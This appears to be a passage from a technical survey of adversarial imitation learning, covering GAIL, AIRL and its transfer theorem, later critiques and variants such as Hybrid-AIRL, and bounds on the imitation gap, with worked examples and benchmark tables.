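The two KL terms together are the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, as Ho and Ermon define it (many texts divide it by two). It is zero only when the occupancy measures are identical, whereas matching a few features can leave other differences. It reaches its maximum of $2\log 2$ when the occupancy measures do not overlap. The constant $-2\log 2$ does not depend on the policy, so lowering the classifier's best score also lowers the divergence.

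In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability $x$. The ideal discriminator then gives these values:

| $x$ | $D^*$, action 1 | $D^*$, action 2 | Reward, action 1 | Reward, action 2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.101 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.020 |
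| 1.0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.59 | infinite | 0.150 |

At $x=0.5$ the learner picks action 1 too rarely, and action 1 gets a higher reward than action 2. At $x=0.9$ it picks action 1 too often, and action 2 gets the higher reward, although the expert still prefers action 1.

### One round of training

GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator, with parameters $w$. Each round has three steps.

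1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take one gradient step on $w$ to increase the average of $\log D_w$ over the expert's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D_w)$ over the learner's.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward $-\log(1-D_w(s,a))$. Estimate the value of each action by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it, and take one TRPO step towards the better actions. If the entropy weight $\lambda$ is above zero, this step also favours randomness. Return to step 1.

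Step 1 uses new trips because a discriminator trained on old ones would estimate how the expert differs from a policy the learner no longer follows.

Taking only one gradient step in step 2 saves computation and limits overfitting. When states and actions are continuous, the learner almost never repeats a logged pair exactly, so a flexible enough classifier trained to completion could output 1 on every logged pair and 0 everywhere else. The learner's reward would then be close to zero whether it drove almost like the expert or into a wall. A partly trained network's output tends to vary more smoothly, so pairs that resemble the expert's get a higher reward than others. Small steps only partly prevent overfitting, because they use the same log and add up over hundreds of rounds.

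The trust region in step 3 guards against noise in the gradient estimate, which is Ho and Ermon's reason for using it. It also matters because the reward is only informative near the current policy. At $x=0.5$ in the table, action 1 has a reward of 0.96 and action 2 has a reward of 0.34, so a learner that fully optimised this reward would always pick action 1. That would move it further from the expert, raising the divergence from 0.101 to 0.150. A TRPO step with a limit of 0.01 only moves $x$ to 0.57, which lowers the divergence to 0.062. Once the discriminator has adjusted, the difference between the two rewards shrinks from 0.62 to about 0.5.

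This calculation assumes an ideal discriminator in every round. After a single gradient step, the actual discriminator only approximates the ideal one, so a policy step that raises the reward does not necessarily lower the divergence.

Later implementations are less strict about step size. Santana's version trains the discriminator for several passes over the data, in small batches, before updating the policy. The policy update can use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is simpler than TRPO but also limits how much the policy changes.

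### The experiments of 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. One of the simplest was balancing a pole on a cart, with four observed numbers and two possible actions. The largest was making a humanoid run, with 376 observed numbers and 17 continuous controls. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on each task's true reward, which was also available to score the imitators. Each demonstration was a trajectory of about 50 state-action pairs. Most datasets held 1 to 25 trajectories, but the humanoid datasets held 80 to 240.

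The experiments compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two versions of the 2016 forerunner with linear rewards, one using Abbeel and Ng's set of weights and the other using Syed and Schapire's. All policies had the same network architecture, and GAIL and the two linear methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment. The table gives average scores for the smallest dataset on six of the tasks, where higher is better.

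| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Cloning | Linear (Abbeel and Ng) | Linear (Syed and Schapire) | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
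| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | – | – | −67 | −4 |

On a scale where the random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%, GAIL reached at least 70% on the first five of these tasks for almost every dataset size. The linear methods did well on Hopper but much worse than random on Ant, a four-legged robot, which shows how much they depend on suitable features. The contrast with cloning was clearest on the humanoid, where GAIL matched the expert with 80 trajectories, while cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance even with 240.

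The results on the three easiest tasks are less informative. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did better than the other methods on these tasks, but several methods reached the maximum score on the pole-balancing task. On the mountain car task, one of the linear methods scored very slightly higher than GAIL in their figures for three of the four dataset sizes. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

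Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL's scores varied very widely and were worse on average than those of random actions, while cloning came fairly close to the expert. With 18 trajectories, cloning averaged −4.8 and GAIL −8.3. Cloning may have done better here because an arm fixed to a base cannot fall over, so early mistakes do less damage. Adding a small entropy term ($\lambda=0.001$) improved GAIL's average with four trajectories from −67 to −32.

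Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on all the other tasks, so most of the experiments that made the method known did not include the term that makes the optimal policy unique in the theory.

### What the small steps cost

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. On each of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, it ran for 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million pairs. On the humanoid, it used 75 million pairs to imitate a dataset of about 4,000. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need about 29 days to collect 25 million pairs and 87 days to collect 75 million.

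Ho and Ermon report that this amount of practice was comparable to what TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. The small steps thus reduced imitation from one reinforcement learning run per candidate reward to roughly one run altogether. This is much less practice than the nested loop requires, but far more than cloning, which requires none. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten the process.

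*Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) says that GAIL still needs a lot of practice because it uses TRPO, an *on-policy* method that learns only from trips made by the current policy. The paper proposes keeping earlier trips in a buffer and learning from those too. This reduces the practice needed, but some of the data then comes from policies the learner no longer uses.

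### GAIL as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Ten years later, researchers mostly use GAIL as a baseline. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared imitation methods on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, giving each method a single expert trajectory and a million steps of practice. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, GAIL averaged 1.9 and behavioral cloning 4.6. Several newer adversarial methods averaged more than 80.

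GAIL had 25 times as much practice on the same four tasks in 2016, which may help explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Practice is probably not the whole explanation, since GAIfO, a variant of GAIL that compares only states, averaged 39 under the same limit as GAIL here. The comparison shows that the original GAIL method is a poor choice when practice is scarce and better adversarial methods are available.

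GAIL looks stronger in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which gave every method the same modern policy optimiser and discriminator settings. Among the hand-designed reward formulas, GAIL's did best on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and came slightly behind that of AIRL, a related method, on simulated robots. But across three small video games, GAIL's average ranged from 32% to 85% of expert performance depending only on how the discriminator was regularised, so a low score for GAIL in another study may reflect the tuning as much as the method.

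Results on other tasks are mostly unfavourable to GAIL. *ARM-IRL* (2025) used GAIL to restore power in an electricity network by switching lines and rerouting data traffic. GAIL did much worse on the combined problem than on either part alone, and AIRL did better. The method in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) generally outperformed its baselines, including GAIL, on robot manipulation.

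In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) compared GAIL with motion tracking on a simulated humanoid robot. Motion tracking uses a hand-written reward for staying close to a recorded movement at every instant. Over 12 movements with five runs each, GAIL achieved about half the return of motion tracking, and its median errors were 1.8 to 2.2 times as large. GAIL's discriminator does not specify which pose belongs to which moment, but GAIL also did worse on a measure that ignores differences in timing, so bad timing alone does not explain the gap. Al-Hafez and colleagues now supply GAIL mainly as a baseline and as a starting point for hybrids that add a task reward to the discriminator's reward.

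*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a different kind of failure, in a table game where players steer a peg to hit a ball. Training was numerically stable, and the discriminator classified only 55–60% of pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. In theory, accuracy that low is a sign of good imitation if the discriminator is ideal, but the learned policy played badly. A weak discriminator can also score near 50% when the imitation is poor. The experimenters had also paused the discriminator's training based on its accuracy, which may have kept the figure low. They do not treat the result as a fundamental limitation of GAIL.

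## How does AIRL try to obtain a usable reward?

When GAIL succeeds, its reward becomes useless because every action earns the same amount. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) gave the discriminator a form in which one part still holds a reward when training succeeds. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), aims to learn a reward that can be frozen and used to train new policies, even where the dynamics have changed.

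### Guided cost learning

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) fitted the maximum entropy model to whole trajectories. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the model gives it the probability

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories. (This is the version for deterministic dynamics.) Fitting the reward means raising the average of $R-\log Z$ over the expert's trajectories. The difficulty is $Z$, because nobody can list every movement a robot arm might make.

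We can instead estimate $Z$ by sampling trajectories from some distribution $q$ and averaging $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$. Suppose the driver's motorway route has a reward of $\log 4$ and local streets have a reward of 0. Then $e^R$ is 4 for the motorway and 1 for local streets, so $Z=5$. A sampler that takes each route half the time gets values of 8 and 2, which average 5. A sampler that takes the motorway 1% of the time gets about 1 on 99 trips out of 100 and 400 on the other, so a reliable estimate takes many trips. A sampler that takes the motorway 80% of the time gets $4/0.8=5$ or $1/0.2=5$, so a single trip gives the exact answer.

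The best sampler therefore chooses trajectories in proportion to $e^R$, as does a policy that maximises expected return plus entropy. In guided cost learning, the policy is both the imitator and the sampler. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy, adds its trajectories to a pool, updates the reward using the pool, and improves the policy a little.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested this on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each of two tasks, putting a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. When the target moved, the robot could train a new policy either while still updating the reward or on a frozen reward it had learned earlier. Both methods worked every time with the plate. With the almonds, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept updating the reward and 34% with the frozen one. They concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward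 explained the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep the policy and discard the reward.

### Filling in the policy's probability

The same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a generative adversarial network in disguise. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio $p(\tau)/(p(\tau)+q(\tau))$, where $p$ is the expert's distribution and $q$ the learner's. But we know how likely a policy is to take each of its own actions, so we can insert $q$ and learn only $p$. With the maximum entropy model in place of $p$, and $f$ standing for $R-\log Z$, the discriminator becomes

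$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{f(\tau)}}{e^{f(\tau)}+q(\tau)}.$$

Their proof has three parts. First, the discriminator is best when $Z$ equals the sampling estimate described above, with half the samples from the expert and half from the learner. Second, at that value of $Z$, the gradient of the discriminator's loss equals the gradient of the maximum entropy objective, so training the discriminator fits the reward. Third, if the policy's reward is the logit, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, the policy maximises expected return plus entropy, up to a constant.

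In the two-action example, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8, so the ideal $f$ is $\log 0.8=-0.22$ for action 1 and $\log 0.2=-1.61$ for action 2. These values do not depend on the learner's probability $x$. When $x$ reaches 0.8, the discriminator outputs one half for both actions, as in GAIL, but $f$ is still higher for action 1 by $\log 4$, or 1.39. The classical nested loop would have found the same reward difference.

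### From trajectories to single steps

Finn, Christiano and colleagues made a theoretical argument, and Fu and colleagues were the first to try the algorithm, which they called GAN-GCL. It imitated poorly. They attributed this to the use of whole trajectories, which makes the estimates noisy and lets the discriminator overfit.

Both problems are plausible. With 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a trajectory discriminator has only 50 positive examples, while a discriminator of single steps has 50,000. Small errors also add up along a trajectory. If $f$ is off by 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, the logit is off by 10 after 1,000 steps. The discriminator's output is then very close to 0 or 1, and small improvements in the policy hardly change it.

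AIRL therefore judges one step at a time:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The policy's reward is again the logit. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi}-\log\frac{\pi}{e^{f}+\pi}=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

Averaged over the learner's trips, the second term adds up to the causal entropy, so the entropy bonus comes with the discriminator.

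Going to single steps has a small cost. Setting this $D$ equal to the ideal discriminator gives

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are the expert's and learner's discounted visits to state $s$. The second term depends on the learner and disappears only when both visit every state equally often. During training, $f$ therefore still mixes the expert's preferences with the learner's current mistakes.

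At the optimum, the visits match and $f=\log\pi_E$. In the maximum entropy model, the expert's policy is $e^{Q-V}$, so

$$f(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=A(s,a).$$

This difference is the *advantage* of an action. It measures how good the action is, including everything that follows it, relative to the value of the state.

### Why an advantage does not transfer

An advantage is a valid reward for the environment in which AIRL learned it, but it is a poor description of the task. Suppose we freeze $f=\log\pi_E$ and train a new policy for return plus entropy under any dynamics at all. The softened value of a state is then

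$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\pi_E(a|s)\,e^{\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}.$$

Setting $V$ to zero everywhere solves this equation, because the expert's action probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is then $e^{Q-V}=\pi_E$, so retraining on an advantage gives the same policy as copying the expert, but more slowly. The new learner picks the same actions as the expert in the same states, even if those actions now lead somewhere different. For example, if roadworks have turned the expert's usual left turn into a dead end, the learner still turns left.

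The general cause is potential-based shaping. Under deterministic dynamics, the advantage is $r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, the true reward plus a shaping term. Demonstrations from one environment can't reveal a shaping term. When a reward function takes only the state and action as input, this term depends on an assumption about which next state follows. If the dynamics change, that assumption is wrong, and the term no longer cancels over a trip.

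Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which we can picture as a taxi depot and two streets. A left turn from the depot leads to street A, a right turn leads to street B, and both streets lead straight back to the depot. The true reward is +1 in street A, −1 in street B and 0 at the depot, with no discounting, so the taxi should always turn left. Shaping with potential 1 for street A, −1 for street B and 0 for the depot moves the reward to the turn. The taxi now earns +1 for turning left, −1 for turning right and 0 for driving back, so every round trip has the same total as before.

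Then somebody swaps the streets, so that left leads to B and right leads to A.

| Round trip | True reward, original roads | Shaped reward, original roads | True reward, swapped roads | Shaped reward, swapped roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and back | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right and back | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A taxi trained on the shaped reward keeps turning left and loses 1 on every trip. One trained on the true reward turns right.

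### Separating the reward from the shaping

In this example, the true reward depends only on where the taxi is, while the shaped reward depends on which way it turns. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that gives the right optimal policy under all dynamics has to be a function of the state alone, assuming the true reward is too. But a discriminator can't use such a function by itself, because it has to recognise the expert's actions. AIRL solves this by splitting $f$ into two learned functions:

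$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward we want to keep, and $h$ absorbs the shaping. The discriminator receives the next state $s'$, which shows the action's effect. Training alternates as in GAIL, except that updating the discriminator trains $g$ and $h$ together, and the policy's reward is $f-\log\pi$. Afterwards, we discard $h$ and train new policies on $g$.

The main theorem states that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, and $h$ equals the value function $V$ up to a constant. The proof is short. At the optimum, $f$ is the advantage, so

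$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Moving everything that depends on $s$ to the left gives

$$\big[g(s)-h(s)\big]-\big[r(s)-V(s)\big]=\gamma\big[V(s')-h(s')\big].$$

The left side does not involve $s'$, so the right side must be the same for every state that can follow $s$. If enough states share successors, the difference between $V$ and $h$ is the same at every state, and so is the difference between $g$ and $r$.

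### What the theorem assumes

"Enough" here refers to a condition that Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition holds if chains of these links connect all states.

The depot example fails this test. Streets A and B are linked because both follow the depot, but the depot is not linked to either street. A reward of 5 at the depot, −4 in street A and −6 in street B depends only on the state, and each round trip still totals +1 or −1, so AIRL cannot distinguish it from the true reward. But in a city where taxis can wait at the depot, a taxi trained on this reward would stay there forever, collecting 5 at every step. The problem disappears if taxis can already wait there during training, because all three states can then follow the depot and are therefore linked.

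The true reward must also depend only on the state. If the expert dislikes hard braking for its own sake, $g(s)$ cannot represent that preference.

A third assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic. When they are random, the ideal $f$ still has one value for each action in a given state, because the expert and the learner face the same transition probabilities. The formula gives a different value for each possible next state, so it can supply only a noisy single-sample estimate of the advantage, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace $h(s')$ with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. They report better results than existing methods on simulated robots with random dynamics, and competitive results when the dynamics are deterministic.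 However, their reward term depends on the action, so the transfer theorem does not cover it.

The theorem describes the optimum but does not show that training reaches it. It also assumes that the expert maximises return plus entropy.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward, of 1. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage instead, and a policy trained on that under new dynamics did only slightly better than acting at random.

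They then ran two harder tests. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, going around the left side of a wall during training and the right side during testing. In the other, a four-legged "ant" robot learned to run and then had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
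| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. Its state-action reward did about as badly as GAIL's unchanged policy, as one would expect if retraining on an advantage amounts to copying. With a state-only reward, the disabled ant reached about 41% of the score it could get from the true reward, while all the other imitation methods scored below zero. The ant found a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs.

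The comparison with GAIL is not quite fair, because only AIRL's policy was trained in the new environment. Fu and colleagues also used a simple linear function for $g$, which may have helped it transfer. They trained the discriminator on the learner's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds, because a reward fitted only to the latest behaviour is hard to optimise from scratch.

Without any change of environment, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL. Each method had 50 demonstrations:

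| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

On Swimmer, GAN-GCL was barely better than random. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered scores only slightly on three tasks but halved the score on HalfCheetah, so a more reusable reward can lead to worse imitation.

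### A failed retest

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) repeated the maze experiment with nine runs per reward and got a very different result. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19 in the original maze and −6.59 in the changed one. Policies trained from scratch on AIRL's state-only reward scored −27.3 and −22.7, so the reward failed even in the maze where AIRL had learned it.

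Yet the policy that AIRL trained alongside that reward scored −5.43, close to the best possible, so the imitation had worked. Two other methods learned the reward from labels or from comparisons between trajectories, and policies retrained on their rewards did well in both mazes. These methods had more information than demonstrations provide, but their success shows that a neural network can learn a usable reward for this maze.

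It is hard to say which of the two AIRL results is more typical, because the implementations differed and even the true reward gave different scores in them. At the least, good imitation in this maze does not guarantee a good reward, and AIRL's original result depends on details that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Replies to the critics

By 2024, several papers had reported that AIRL imitated poorly, that its rewards transferred poorly, or that its proof was unconvincing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues answered all three complaints in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

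They attributed AIRL's shortcomings in imitation to its reinforcement learning algorithm. They replaced it with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which learns from stored trajectories as well as new ones and includes an entropy bonus. They also updated the policy several times per discriminator update to limit the discriminator's overfitting. On four simulated robots with a million steps of practice, this version learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance. They do not claim it beats newer imitation methods.

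The same change made transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues tested rewards on three altered mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long, and the rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best, and nearly matched SAC on the true reward. To check that this wasn't luck, they repeated the test with rewards from five random points late in training, as well as the final one, and the results were consistently good. This is the strongest evidence since 2018 that AIRL's rewards can transfer, though it comes from the same two families of tasks.

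Their explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They argue that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the policy and therefore on the training environment. This assumes that the expert maximises only return, but in AIRL's derivation the expert also values entropy, and the extra term cancels when the entropy weights are equal. A few months later, two of the same researchers gave a different explanation in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), attributing the failure to noise from reweighting trips made by older policies. But standard SAC doesn't reweight its stored trips. It seems well supported that PPO gives more transferable rewards than SAC in these tests, but the reason remains open.

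On the proof, Zhang and colleagues replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let $P$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. They require

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1,$$

which means that only constant functions $u$ satisfy $Pu=u$. Their motivating example has three states. The taxi can never leave two of them, and the third leads to each of the three with equal probability. All the states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2. This exposes a real gap in the original argument if chance picks the road, because the equations then restrict only an average over the three roads.

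However, the new condition also has a gap. In the depot example, $P-I$ has rank 2, as the condition requires for three states. Yet the rewards 0, +1, −1 and 5, −4, −6 both make the same driving optimal there, and they lead to different behaviour where taxis can wait. The proof wrongly uses the equation $(P-I)u=0$, whose right-hand side should be the unknown difference between the two rewards.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also show that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments if the transition probabilities are random. They conclude that AIRL's framework does not cause poor transfer. This result inherits the gap in the proof. It also describes environments in which nearly every state can lead directly to every other, whereas a move in a maze leads only to neighbouring positions. They extend the analysis to environments with a few obstacles, but their simulations matched the theory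 less closely as the obstacles got wider.

### Hybrid-AIRL

Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, set transfer aside and asked whether a learned reward can at least train a new policy in the same environment. They use the state-action version of AIRL with three additions. The policy's loss includes a term for copying the expert's actions directly, as in behavioural cloning. They add random noise to the learner's actions before passing them to the discriminator, so that it does not overfit once the policy is close to the expert. Where the true rewards of the demonstrated steps are available, the discriminator also learns to predict them.

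The experiments compared Hybrid-AIRL with AIRL on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. Policies trained from scratch on the frozen Hybrid-AIRL reward did as well as or better than policies trained on AIRL's. One task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires rocking back and forth to build up speed. AIRL's reward was higher for pushing right almost everywhere, so the new policy never learned to rock. Under Hybrid-AIRL's reward, the better direction depended on the situation, and the new policy reached the goal. On this task, placing a moderate weight on predicting the true reward improved the learned one. Using the true reward makes the comparison uneven, since imitation learning normally assumes that it is unavailable.

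Their poker experiment avoids this problem because it used no true rewards. The demonstrations were more than a million decisions by strong players in two-player limit hold'em. Silue and colleagues trained one agent on each learned reward and played it against an agent trained on the money won or lost in each hand. The agent with AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, while the agent with Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The opponent was the default agent of a software library, though, and the data contained no folds, because folded cards stay hidden.

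Hybrid-AIRL therefore improves the reward for retraining in the same environment, even in a game with much chance and hidden information. Its reward still depends on the action, so AIRL's transfer theorem does not apply. Silue and colleagues leave learning rewards that still work when the dynamics change to future work.

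## What does a near-equilibrium guarantee about the learner's behaviour?

AIRL's theorem describes an exact optimum, but training always stops short of one. How much the remaining mismatch lowers the learner's performance depends on what the two players compare. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues worked out this loss in performance for three versions of the imitation game.

### Matching moments

A *moment* is the expected value, under a policy, of some function of states and actions, such as the number of hard stops per trip. The expected return is the moment whose function is the reward. If the learner matches the expert's moments for every function in a class that contains the true reward, the two have the same expected return. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is the special case in which the class consists of weighted sums of features.

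Near an equilibrium, the match is only approximate. Take trips of $T$ steps without discounting, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let the payoff be the average difference per step:

$$U(\pi,f)=\frac{1}{T}\big[J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f)\big].$$

The reward player chooses $f$ from the allowed rewards divided by 2, which keeps the payoff between −1 and 1. Suppose training ends at a policy $\hat\pi$ and a function $\hat f$ from which neither player could gain more than $\epsilon/2$ by changing alone. The policy player could bring the payoff to zero by copying the expert, so the current payoff is at most $\epsilon/2$. The reward player could raise it by at most another $\epsilon/2$, so no $f$ gives a payoff above $\epsilon$, the *matching error*. Half the true reward, $r/2$, is one of the available functions, and therefore

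$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)=2T\,U(\hat\pi,r/2)\le 2\epsilon T.$$

The imitation gap grows in proportion to the length of the trip. The argument holds for any algorithm that gets this close to an equilibrium, as long as the learner's policy class contains the expert and the reward class contains the true reward.

The final reward $\hat f$ no longer appears in the bound, which covers only the policy. Even at an exact equilibrium, $\hat f$ can be flat and therefore useless for retraining, as in the two-action example without entropy.

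### Rewards or action values

The other two games compare the values of actions instead of rewards. They follow from an identity called the performance difference lemma, which we can derive by imagining a trip with a change of driver. The expert drives the first $k$ junctions and the learner drives the rest. Raising $k$ by one gives the expert one more choice. The expected return changes by the value of the expert's action minus the value of the learner's, assuming that the learner drives from then on. Adding up these changes from $k=0$ to $k=T$ gives

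$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi_E)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi(s,\pi_E)$ is the average value of the expert's actions in state $s$ when the learner takes over afterwards. The states come from the expert's trips, so a log is enough to evaluate the sum. If the learner drives first and the expert finishes, the same reasoning gives a sum over the *learner's* states, with the expert's action values $Q^{\pi_E}$.

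Neither set of action values is known, so the reward player again picks the worst function from a class. In the first case, the class must contain the action values of every possible learner under every allowed reward. This class may be far more complex than a class of rewards, because action values also depend on the dynamics. The second case needs only the expert's action values, but it requires asking the expert what to do in each state the learner reaches.

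| Game | Compares | Learner must practise | Expert must answer questions | Largest imitation gap | With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $H=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rewards over whole trips | Yes | No | $2\epsilon T$ | 2 |
| Off-policy Q | Action values in the expert's states | No | No | $2\epsilon T^2$ | 200 |
| On-policy Q | Action values in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | $\epsilon HT$ | 5 |

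In each row, $\epsilon$ is the error as a fraction of the largest possible payoff. GAIL plays the reward game or a close variant of it, and behavioural cloning plays the off-policy game. DAgger, a method from 2011, plays the on-policy game. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far.

The bound of 200 guarantees nothing, because 100 rewards between −1 and 1 give returns from −100 to 100, so no policy can fall short by more than 200. To guarantee a gap of at most 2, the off-policy game needs a matching error of 0.0001, one hundredth of the error that the reward game needs. The extra factor of $T$ arises because one action can affect every later reward, so a small error in action values can mean a large loss in return.

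The constant $H$ is the *recoverability* of the problem (unrelated to the entropy $H(\pi)$). It bounds how much one action can change the return, compared with the expert's choice, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $H$ is small if the expert can get back to the route within a few blocks of a wrong turn, and close to $T$ if the wrong turn leads onto a ferry. When $H$ is close to $T$, the on-policy bound is also of order $\epsilon T^2$. Recoverability depends on the allowed rewards as well as the expert, because a detour that adds little time may cost a lot of money.

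### The cliff

Swamy and colleagues use an example called CLIFF to show that the first two bounds can't be improved beyond a constant factor. At the first step, one action keeps the learner on a road along a cliff, and the other takes it over the edge to the bottom, where it stays for the rest of the trip. The expert never goes over. The learner receives a penalty of 1 for going over and another 1 for each step it spends at the bottom.

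In the reward game, a learner that goes over the edge with probability 0.01 has a matching error of about 0.01, because the reward player can penalise every step at the bottom. Over 100 steps, the learner loses 1 on average, which is half the bound.

The off-policy game uses only states that the expert visited, which do not include the bottom of the cliff. The reward player can therefore penalise the wrong action at the first step but nothing after it. A learner that goes over the edge on *every* trip loses 100, but it is wrong at only one of the expert's 100 steps, so its matching error is again 0.01.

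For the on-policy game, the worst example in the paper has a gap of order $\epsilon T$, which leaves a factor of $H$ between the upper and lower bounds. But a learner that falls can't recover by querying the expert. If the edge is always within reach and the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step, it spends about 37 of 100 steps at the bottom. To lose only one step on average, it can err only about once in 5,000 choices. The reward game's bound still holds here, but a matching error of 0.01 is much harder to reach.

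### One algorithm for each game

AdVIL trains two neural networks on a fixed log to play the off-policy game. In each round, the discriminator takes a step to separate its scores for the expert's logged actions from those for the actions the policy proposes in the same states. The policy then takes a smaller step to reduce the difference. Cloning weights all errors of the same size equally, but AdVIL's discriminator can weight some more than others. On simulated robots, AdVIL matched cloning on most tasks, and it matched ValueDICE, an earlier off-policy method, with about a tenth of the computation.

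AdRIL plays the reward game without training a discriminator network. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the expert's pairs, minus its average similarity to all the pairs the learner has visited so far. The policy maximises this reward plus entropy, and adding its new trajectories to the visited pairs then changes the reward. SQIL, an older method, amounts to AdRIL with a reward that never updates. In the tests, AdRIL's performance never collapsed as SQIL's could, and it outperformed GAIL on every task. On HalfCheetah it also needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning, though cloning caught up with enough data.

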